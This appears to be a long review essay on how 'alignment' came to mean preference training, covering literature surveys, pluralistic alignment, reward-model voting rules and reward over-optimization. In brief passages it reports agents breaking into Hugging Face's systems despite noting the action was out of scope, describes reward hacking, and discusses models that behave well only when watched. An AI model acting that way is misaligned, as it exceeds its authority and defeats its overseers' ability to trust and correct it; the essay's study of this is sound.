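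Leike's definition concerns how a system behaves, while Christiano's concerns what it is trying to do. A system that tries to help but gets a date wrong is aligned by Christiano's definition, even though it hasn't done what the user intended. A system that behaves well only when watched could pass every test, but it would not be aligned by Christiano's definition. Preference training rewards answers that a judge can see, so it fits Leike's definition more easily. Leike later worked on InstructGPT, so the behavioral meaning came to OpenAI's products from safety researchers.

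In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, separated several things that an AI could align with. Suppose someone who has resolved to stop gambling asks a chatbot for the best odds on tonight's match. The right response depends on the target:

| Target | What the AI should do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Lists the odds |
| Intentions | What the person means it to do | Lists odds from bookmakers the person can actually use |
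| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior suggests they prefer | Starts suggesting bets, because the person usually places one |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and well informed | Mentions the resolution and the likely losses |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Discourages the bet |
| Values | What is morally right, as individuals or society define it | Also considers the family that needs the money |

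Gabriel thought values were the best target for alignment, and Shen and colleagues agree, though they concede that someone still has to decide which values to use and who chooses them. Preference training has a less ambitious target, the choices people make between answers, and those people usually aren't the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers.

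### How the chatbot meaning spread

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. This gave developers three qualities to measure, but no fixed definition of any of them. In its next paper, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) points out that Anthropic's stated goal in that paper was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean".

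In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues made the user the standard for alignment. They wrote that language models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that "these models are not aligned with their users". On this view, a factual mistake is a failure of alignment even if nothing is wrong with the model's aims.

Later papers used the word even more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński describe a concept of alignment they call "task reliability", under which any output short of the best possible one is a sign of misalignment, and aligning a model means little more than making it better at its task. They cite researchers who "align" a vision model so that it describes pictures accurately, or a language model so that it makes up fewer facts.

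Recent papers usually define alignment much more broadly. Jha and colleagues quote work from 2023 and 2024 in which AI systems must "adhere to or act in accordance with human values". Another 2024 paper calls for developers to tune models "according to the social norms and values of their user community". In 2026 Bao and colleagues described ordinary alignment as matching "broadly shared human values" and, in the same sentence, named preference learning as the means. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, notes that researchers commonly describe alignment as making AI act on human intentions or values, but in practice work on RLHF, robustness, interpretability and evaluation for existing models.

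In a typical paper from these years that calls a model "aligned", the introduction refers to human values, while the experiments often show that a judge prefers the model's answers. Readers can therefore easily take a higher win rate as progress on the larger problem of aligning models with human values.

### Meanings that conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that some uses of the word describe goals that can conflict. Besides task reliability, they identify two ideals. "Social judiciousness" means that a system doesn't create or worsen harmful trends, such as discrimination or misinformation, where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" means that a very capable future system doesn't pursue goals that lead it to escape human control.

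The three ideals differ in what researchers are supposed to align and the standard it should meet. Task reliability concerns behavior that developers can measure. Social judiciousness also includes the people and institutions around the system, so a recommendation algorithm could do exactly what its designers wanted and still be misaligned because it polarizes its users. Takeover avoidance concerns an advanced system's ultimate goals.

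Jha and colleagues' main example of a conflict is research that makes models state fewer falsehoods. This improves task reliability and may also reduce misinformation. But someone worried about takeover could object that it also makes a system more competent, and therefore more dangerous if it has bad goals. The argument assumes that the work comes without specific safeguards, and Jha and colleagues don't measure the added danger. Most researchers would probably accept that risk for a chatbot. Still, two people who both say they work on alignment could reasonably disagree about whether the same paper is progress.

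### Reviews of how papers use the word

Large surveys have tended to expand the field's boundaries. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) define alignment, as is common, in terms of human intentions and values, and say that it concerns systems' objectives more than their capabilities. They then cover robustness, interpretability, control and ethics. They call training an aligned system "forward alignment", and testing and governing it "backward alignment". Forward alignment includes preference training and methods for coping with unfamiliar situations.

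Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024 in machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. They found that researchers often use "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably. They also added another meaning of alignment, "aligning humans to AI", which includes helping people understand, criticize and adapt to AI systems. Most researchers may mean something much narrower by the word than such frameworks include.

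Three other reviews looked at whether researchers specify what they are aligning a system with. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, drawn from a search of a large academic database up to November 2023. It found the definitions "diverse and often shallow", and some papers had none. The selection rules favored papers that tried to define the term, so the rest of the literature may be even vaguer.

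McKinlay and colleagues also found that publishing on value alignment began in earnest around 2015. The main worry in these papers was the growing autonomy of artificial agents, and the mix of themes stayed broadly the same over time. That stability is a reason to doubt that work prompted by ChatGPT replaced the older research. But the review ended only a year after ChatGPT's release and covered only English-language computer science papers, and one person coded all the papers.

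Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined the years that McKinlay's review mostly missed. They started with 37,260 abstracts from language-processing publications between 2022 and 2025 and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, including "alignment", "value" and "preferences". Software then removed clearly irrelevant groups of papers, such as those on medical text, which left 790. Three people read the remaining titles and abstracts and found that only 497 of the papers were about alignment. More than a third of the papers that passed both automatic filters were false positives, which suggests that counts based on keywords alone may be unreliable.

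Of the 497 papers, Dönmez and Falenska kept 281 that dealt with text and with socially desirable behavior. The annotators recorded what each paper's system was meant to align with, and their most common label was "underspecified". Among the papers that stated a target, safety was the most common. A separate analysis put 75 of the 281 papers (27 percent) in a group where alignment means optimizing for preferences.

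A paper may state its target outside the abstract, so the first result probably overstates the vagueness. The 27 percent figure probably understates how much of all alignment research concerns preferences, because the selection left out purely technical papers. A paper that only improved the DPO loss, for example, would probably not have been selected.

Smart and colleagues found a much stronger emphasis on preferences in 94 papers on value alignment. By their reading, 79 percent of the papers don't define or describe values, 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 percent don't identify the people whose values the system should follow.

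The way they chose the papers helps explain the 82 percent. They looked for papers that cited four well-known works: the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, the InstructGPT paper, and two Anthropic papers on helpful and harmless assistants. They sorted the results by citations and discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Researchers who cite those four works are likely to use preferences, so a sample that started from work by Russell or a philosopher would probably have given a lower figure.

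The 79 percent figure has a different weakness, since pairs of readers agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values. Their kappa was 0.22, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. They agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues say they were not trying to produce an objective survey. The three reviews chose their papers in different ways, but all found many with missing or unclear targets.

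To explain why the vagueness persists, Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to an empty signifier, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that unites people because each group can give it its own meaning. Almost nobody objects to aligning AI with human values when those values are left unspecified. The meanings they found include doing what a person wants, following their idealized preferences, avoiding suffering and preventing catastrophe in the far future.

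Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't count how often each meaning occurs. More practically, they classify preference data by two choices that the people collecting it have to make.

| | Raters receive detailed definitions | Raters decide what the words mean |
|---|---|---|
| **General quality** | OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries | Votes on Chatbot Arena |
| **Named qualities** | Google's LaMDA chatbot, with safety defined by company principles | Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness |

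Models trained on these four kinds of data would all count as aligned, but they would have learned different things. A model trained on LaMDA's data learns a company's rules, while one trained on Arena votes learns what visitors like. Some researchers showed raters an edited answer and asked how much the edit had improved its "alignment with human values", without defining the phrase.

### Does RLHF make up 82.9 percent of alignment research?

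In an appendix, Bao and colleagues use Google Scholar to compare four groups of alignment publications. The groups were fairly balanced in 2022, but in 2025 "General Alignment", which includes RLHF, instruction tuning and DPO, accounted for 82.9 percent of publications. The other three groups covered methods that handle several objectives at once, disagreement and democratic choice, and uncertainty and interaction.

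The search terms largely determine this result. A document counted as General Alignment if it mentioned large language models and one of eight terms, such as "RLHF", "Instruction Tuning" or "Reward Modeling", even if it never used the word "alignment". Google Scholar searches the full text of many papers, so a study of a medical chatbot could qualify because of one sentence about the chatbot's training.

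The other groups had to rely partly on phrases that few researchers use, such as "Negotiable Alignment" and "Dynamic Arbitration". Some of their other terms, such as "Constrained Optimization" and "Pareto Optimal", were too broad because they appear in engineering and economics papers that have nothing to do with human values. These errors push the percentage in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell which matters more without reading a sample of the results. A paper could also match several groups, and Bao and colleagues don't say how they handled duplicates.

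None of the groups covers deception, interpretability or the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. The remaining 17.1 percent is therefore not the share of alignment research about something other than preferences. Including those subjects in the search would have lowered the 82.9 percent, perhaps by a lot.

New vocabulary also exaggerates the growth since 2022. The search terms include "Constitutional AI", which dates from December 2022, and "direct preference optimization", which dates from 2023, so earlier papers could not have used them. Bao and colleagues say the 2025 figures include papers only through January, but they also say the three smaller groups had grown three- to fourfold since 2022. One month is unlikely to produce three to four times as many papers as all of 2022, so the figures may be cumulative or the stated date may be wrong.

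Taken at face value, the percentages imply that the number of papers mentioning preference methods grew very quickly. The other groups grew 3.5-fold but ended up with only 17.1 percent of the total. If General Alignment began with between a quarter and a third, it must have grown roughly 35- to 50-fold. Preference methods didn't replace the other approaches, which grew about as fast as language-model research as a whole, also up 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2024 in Xia and colleagues' count.

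For comparison, alignment training made up less than a fifth of safety papers in both large conference counts, and preference optimization made up 27 percent of Dönmez and Falenska's papers. The share of "alignment research" that concerns preferences can therefore range from under 20 to over 80 percent, depending on what else is counted. The 82.9 percent figure is best read as evidence that terms such as RLHF became common in writing about language models.

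### Whether the broader meaning does harm

David Krueger, a researcher who worked on existential risk from AI long before ChatGPT, thinks the broader meaning is dangerous. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he argues that "alignment" originally meant making an AI so faithful to people's interests that they could safely let it make decisions for them. After GPT-3, researchers began to use the word for "getting LLMs to do what we want", which he distinguishes from getting them to want to do it.

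GPT-3 shows why the use of the word "alignment" changed. It could correctly continue a short list of fruits and their French names, so it could translate before any further training. Getting it to translate on request looked like a simple case of the original alignment problem.

Krueger objects that success in this case doesn't establish the other things people associate with the word. Developers may call a model aligned because it seems so to them, without strong evidence that they can trust it. He calls this the assurance problem and thinks it could be harder than alignment itself. Good behavior from a tool that waits for its next instruction is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it acts on its own for long periods. The methods may fail on more capable systems, and an AI that faithfully served a profit-seeking company could still harm the public. He thinks all of these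 confusions make the situation seem better than it is.

He doesn't show how often readers are misled, but Smart and colleagues describe one case that suggests his worry is realistic. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives, relying on the company's claim that its training method made them value-aligned. No one had independently evaluated the claim. A buyer who took "aligned" to mean only "trained to follow Anthropic's written principles" would have had more reason to ask for evidence.

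The broader use of the word also drew attention to the original problem. Krueger says that questions most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field "almost overnight". Researchers could now train a model, observe how it failed and compare remedies, as Christiano had hoped when he began working on RLHF. They can benefit from this without treating the chatbot as the whole problem. Jha and colleagues suggest that researchers distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxy" they measure. Researchers presenting a DPO variant, for example, could say that it improves agreement with GPT-4's ratings and let readers judge how much that matters for anything else.

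Other critics think preferences are the wrong target for alignment. Smart and colleagues build on a critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, who call the usual approach "preferentist". This approach assumes that preferences adequately represent what people value, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that training an AI on data about preferences will make it safe. Each of these assumptions can fail. For example, a person who values honesty can still choose a flattering answer, and their choice may depend on how tired they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model how people weigh and revise their values with limited time and knowledge.

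Smart and colleagues trace these assumptions to economics, where researchers have long inferred what people want from what they choose. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to be their source. In 2014, Russell described the goal as maximizing value for humans, and by 2016 academics had proposed learning people's goals from their behavior. Commercial chatbots were built on this existing theory and spread the preference-based approach far more widely.

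These critics and Krueger want different things. A model trained on a careful account of human values might still conceal its aims, which would leave Krueger's problem unsolved. A model that sincerely wanted to satisfy its user's every preference would pass Christiano's test but not Zhi-Xuan's. Smart and colleagues are also skeptical of the catastrophic-risk research that Krueger wants to protect from confusion. They regard the belief that aligning AI with human values would prevent a disaster as contested.

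### "Post-training" and a narrower sense of alignment

Developers have since begun to call the technical work "post-training". The title of the 2023 Zephyr paper describes its method as the distillation of "LM alignment", while the title of the Tülu 3 paper, published 13 months later, refers to "post-training". Both projects used DPO, but Tülu 3 added verifiable rewards. The more general term suited this mixture better, since it would have been odd to describe practice at math problems as learning human values.

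Two titles are too few to establish a trend, and none of the reviews counts how often laboratories use each term. The laboratories' technical reports from 2022 onward would be easy to compare. If "post-training" replaced "alignment" as the name for the same methods, the number of papers on alignment could level off or fall even if the research didn't change.

With another term available for routine training, "alignment" could return to its earlier meaning, and research on agents shows signs of this. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classify unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behavior as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. METR used the term "misalignment incident" for the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.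 One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

This is much closer to researchers' concerns in 2016 than a dull or badly formatted answer is. Arena makes a similar distinction by keeping its new alignment ranking separate from its popularity rankings.

The narrower meaning is still unclear at its boundary, because an honest factual mistake is also unintended. Großmann adds that people can decide what they "intended" after seeing the result, in which case almost any bad outcome could count as misalignment. He recommends specifying the intended behavior in advance. His objection is weaker in the Hugging Face case, where an agent recorded in its own notes that the action was out of bounds.

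Academic usage has changed less. Großmann himself defines alignment as making AI act in accordance with human values, and the title of one ICLR 2026 paper described earlier applies "LLM alignment" to a better way of learning from ranked lists. Even the narrower definitions only partly return to Christiano's, because they classify what a system does rather than what it is trying to do, which investigators still have to infer from its actions and written reasoning.

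## Research on pluralistic and cultural alignment

Saying that a model is aligned with human preferences doesn't specify which humans. In early 2023, academics began to study this question with data, at first by giving language models questions from public opinion polls. Others then collected preferences from people in many countries, or analyzed mathematically what happens to people whose preferences are overridden. Researchers call this work pluralistic alignment because it aims to make AI systems reflect differing values instead of one average preference.

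### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to answer 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every option, so a model's opinion took the same form as a poll result, such as 60 percent for one option and 40 percent for another.

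They measured the gap between a model and the public with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability that would have to move to turn one result into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Their score is the average over all questions of:

1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the distance and N is the number of options. Suppose everyone in a poll answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

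All 60 demographic groups in the study resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. The table shows how closely three OpenAI models matched people of different political views.

| Group | davinci (no feedback training) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
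| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The RLHF model matched liberals better than conservatives, but it was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. These results therefore don't show that human feedback simply made the models liberal. The RLHF model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, so its answers implied an approval rating of over 99 percent for Joe Biden, while real liberals disagree much more than that.

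These models also differed in their pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Esin Durmus, who had worked on the Stanford study, then led a worldwide version at Anthropic. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined the effect more directly by giving one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

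They used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is a country's, M is the average of the two, and KL is the divergence that RLHF uses as a penalty. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. If a public splits 60–40 between two answers and a model always gives the majority's answer, the distance between them is 0.49.

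By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Its answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how someone from Russia would answer, but not when it was only asked in Russian. Even then, it sometimes gave a caricature of Russian views. Answering as a Russian on whether sex between unmarried adults is moral, it chose "morally unacceptable" 74 percent of the time and "morally acceptable" 0.5 percent of the time, compared with about 31 and 42 percent among actual Russians.

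Both studies tested multiple-choice answers, and a model may behave differently in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues also warned developers not to aim for a perfect match with public opinion, since it would reproduce the public's prejudices.

### PRISM

Polls record what people think about society, not which chatbot answers they like. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models in late 2023. Hannah Rose Kirk had also led the paper that compared "alignment" to an empty signifier.

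Participants first described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected to their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a sliding scale and continued with the best one. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, all linked to the raters' anonymized profiles.

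Participants mostly agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it should reflect their values, with widely spread scores that averaged 54.

The ranking of models depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while a small Llama model dropped seven places among participants in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr did very well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings.

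Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's choice of raters. They drew small groups from the representative American sample, let each group choose its favorite model, and checked how much everyone else liked that model. Groups of 10 chose unpopular models more often than groups of 100 did. All-male groups tended to choose models that other people liked less. Compared with mixed groups, groups of 100 white people chose models that the whole population liked slightly more but non-white people liked less.

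The most popular model among Americans was the favorite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected if all four were equally good, but people still usually preferred one of the other models.

PRISM's participants were all English speakers recruited through an online work platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of raters matters than it is of what people in any particular country want.

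### Three forms of pluralism

If no single answer suits everyone, a developer has to decide what the model should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three options. One survey question that Durmus's team used shows how these options differ. It asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

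| Form | What the model does | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Explains why reasonable people choose either one | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Chooses the economy when asked to answer as someone who puts living standards first | Which viewpoints users may select |
| Distributional pluralism | Chooses the economy in about 41 of 100 attempts if it represents Americans, or 83 if it represents Russians | Which population it should match |

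Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. It suits advice, though it can give a weak position more credit than it deserves. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but would be strange in customer service, where two people with the same question should get the same answer. A model can't satisfy every form of pluralism in the table at once, because a model that always explains both sides will never match a population in which most people take one side.

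Sorensen and colleagues suspected that ordinary alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, because pretraining rewards a model for producing each opinion about as often as it occurs in the text, and alignment training does not. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models' answers and Americans' survey answers, before and after alignment training.

| Model | Distance before | Distance after |
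|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA, tuned as Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Every model moved further from the public. But Alpaca had only instruction tuning, so preference training can't be the whole explanation.

### What happens to a 40 percent minority

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their elderly mother should move in with them. Answer A recommends a good care home, and answer B says the family should take her in. Of the people who judge the answers, 60 percent prefer A and 40 percent prefer B.

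A reward model based on Bradley–Terry will put A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. So far the minority has lost nothing, because this gap correctly predicts that 40 percent will choose B. The minority disappears in the next stage, because the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If the two answers start out equally likely, the result depends on β, the price of drifting from the starting model:

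| β | How often the model gives A | How often it gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

With a low β, a model trained on a divided public, whether by RLHF or DPO, behaves as if the public were nearly unanimous.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most customers but may greatly harm those who need the money.

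Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows which voting rule a reward model follows. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it is the Borda count, named after an 18th-century French scholar. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another candidate answer, averaged over the other candidates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has reduced the loss as far as possible, changing any reward slightly no longer helps, which requires that:

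Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

Here z is another candidate answer. The right side increases with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score always has the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

The rule can produce surprising results with a third answer. Suppose answer C lays out both options for the mother. The 60 percent rank the answers A, C, B, and the 40 percent rank them C, B, A.

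| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

Most people prefer A to either of the others, but C gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. The fitted reward model would predict that 58 percent of people prefer C to A, when only 40 percent do. Averaging therefore doesn't always favor the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors compromise, and that critics say it favors bland options. Some developers reduce each pair to a majority vote before training, which amounts to using a different rule, the Copeland rule, under which A wins.

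The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the developers added three paraphrases of C, each as good as the original, C's score would fall to 58 percent and A would win, even though nobody had changed their mind. Such near-copies are common because developers usually sample the candidates from a language model. People can also manipulate the rule. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer B to C, C's score would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

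Social choice theory can't tell a developer which rule is right, but it makes the choice explicit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving every member of a "jury" a separate score for each answer and combining the scores with a formula like this:

w = ( average of s^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here, s is one person's score, and α controls how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. Suppose A is worth 10 to each member of a 60% majority and 1 to each member of the minority, while C is worth 6 to everyone. When α is 0, the formula is an ordinary average, and A scores higher, with 6.4 to C's 6. As α grows, the result approaches the score of the worst-off person, which is 6 for C and only 1 for A. The formula requires a common scale of satisfaction, which pairwise comparisons don't provide.

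*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell, Nathan Lambert and others, argues that social choice theory should help decide who gives feedback and what kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest change. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range indicates that people may disagree about it. The method detected the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in Anthropic's data, and avoiding answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to favor jailbroken replies.

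### Similar answers and larger datasets

A preference dataset can capture disagreement only if the answers people choose between differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they are often similar. The study collected 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers and found that models repeated themselves and one another. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river or a weaver. Reward models and AI judges were also worse at predicting people's ratings of answers that people disagreed about.

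This sameness may have causes other than preference training. Companies pretrain on much of the same web text, and many developers train on the output of other companies' models. The study is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of what causes it.

Datasets have grown since PRISM. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) describes a project that records the views of about 15,000 people in five countries on ten specific uses of AI. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Meta researchers used a sample of the same size and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. They therefore had models write deliberately different answers for people to compare, and released almost 200,000 comparisons. This probably improves the data more than adding raters would, because raters can only choose among the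 answers they are shown.

Methods for making models more pluralistic have had mixed results. Modular Pluralism combines a general model with smaller ones that represent particular communities. *VITAL* (2025) tested it on health questions and found that simply prompting an ordinary model worked better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several reasonable views.

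### Nationality as a stand-in for culture

Much of this research compares countries, because international surveys report results that way. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that averaging a country's answers hides the disagreement within it. If 60 percent of people in one country prefer A and 60 percent in an equally large country prefer B, a chatbot that gives everyone A disappoints half of all users. A chatbot that chooses by nationality still disappoints 40 percent. Using nationality therefore helps, but less than a map of national averages would suggest.

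PRISM also found that gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion helped predict what people wanted to discuss, but only 11 percent of the possible links were statistically significant. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

Drawing on work by Qadri and colleagues, Peter and Devlin object that a culture is not a fixed set of answers for a model to learn, because communities constantly argue about their own cultures. Dönmez and Falenska add that social scientists usually describe cultures as weighting the same values differently, which makes separate national value systems a poor starting point. They also reviewed language-processing papers and found that researchers often failed to say clearly which population a model was supposed to serve.

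The problem may also be more complicated than bias toward Americans. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's mix of cultural values matched no real population. A developer could make a model less like Americans without making it more like any other population.

Using simulated people as raters may make these problems worse. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PERSONA, a dataset of synthetic feedback from 1,500 artificial users. If a model's survey answers caricature Russians, there is little reason to trust its imitation of a Russian rater without checking it against real Russian raters.

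### Where the research came from

The question of whose preferences count is older than ChatGPT. Gabriel wrote about it in 2020, and other academics were already studying how people disagree when they label text as offensive. In late 2022, DeepMind researchers presented a model that wrote statements intended to win agreement from people with different opinions, and they must have done most of that work before ChatGPT came out.

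The acknowledgments show a mixture of supporters:

| Work | Main institutions | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Stanford | Open Philanthropy, Stanford |
| Durmus and colleagues | Anthropic | – |
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | Oxford and others | Meta, Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and public research funders, plus access or credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| Sorensen and colleagues | University of Washington and others | US defense research agencies, the Institute for Humane Studies, the Allen Institute for AI |

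Four papers are too few to represent the field, but they are evidence against the idea that company grants created it. The earliest survey study relied on support from a university and a charity, and it appeared months before OpenAI awarded its Democratic Inputs grants. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder in the counts of safety papers, so some of the charity money behind safety research paid for work on whose opinions chatbots reflect.

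These papers mostly give reasons such as fairness, democratic participation and the danger that people's views will become more alike. Companies' need for customers around the world is also a plausible motive, especially for Meta, but the papers' subjects fit their stated reasons too. PRISM, for example, steered people toward controversial topics, which a company would often prefer its chatbot to avoid. Commercial needs are easier to see in some later work, such as *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which adapts steerable pluralism to organizations that want a model to follow their own policies.

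The question therefore seems to have come from ethics and social science, while ChatGPT and its rivals made it urgent and gave researchers systems to test. With DPO variants, by contrast, cheap tools and shared rankings did more to determine what academics studied. Pluralism remained a fairly small subject. In Dönmez and Falenska's review, cultural alignment was a middle-sized topic, much smaller than safety.

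### Effects on deployed models

There is little evidence that this research has changed the models companies sell. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its models. Their principles overlapped little with the company's own, and according to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in later models. Peter and Devlin describe such projects as consultation, since the participants had no power over the final model.

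In 2025, OpenAI compared its written rules for model behavior with the views of about 1,000 people from various countries and revised some of the rules. But written principles may not be enough. The Anthropic model that Durmus's team tested already had principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and its answers were still closer to Americans' than to most other people's.

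Steerable pluralism is the form closest to what companies offer, because users can tell a chatbot how to respond. OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in July 2023, seven months before Sorensen and colleagues published their definitions. Customers' desire for a more adaptable product is enough to explain that feature, without any academic influence.

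## Experiments linking preference training to larger risks

Preference training can go wrong even when everyone agrees on what they want, and some of those failures could matter far more in very capable systems. If training teaches a model to win approval it hasn't earned, supervisors may miss dangerous behavior. Publishing a model's parameters is also riskier than it seems if a little further training can undo its safeguards.

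Researchers have studied these failures in ordinary language models that summarize posts, answer reading questions or write code. None of these models could have caused a catastrophe, so any claim about very large harms based on these results is an inference.

### Reward over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when the score from a learned reward model keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a GPT model learned to steer every text toward a wedding party because the reward model gave weddings high scores.

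*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses three possible answers to one prompt to illustrate the problem. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Share at the start | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
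| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Anyone who checked this reward on typical answers would be satisfied, since it correctly ranks A above B and the model almost never writes C. But C, the worst answer, has the highest reward. The formula for the best model under the RLHF objective gives these results as developers lower β, the price of drifting:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average true quality |
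|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training improves the answers because it mostly replaces B with A. Heavier training replaces A with C to gain 0.02 points of reward.

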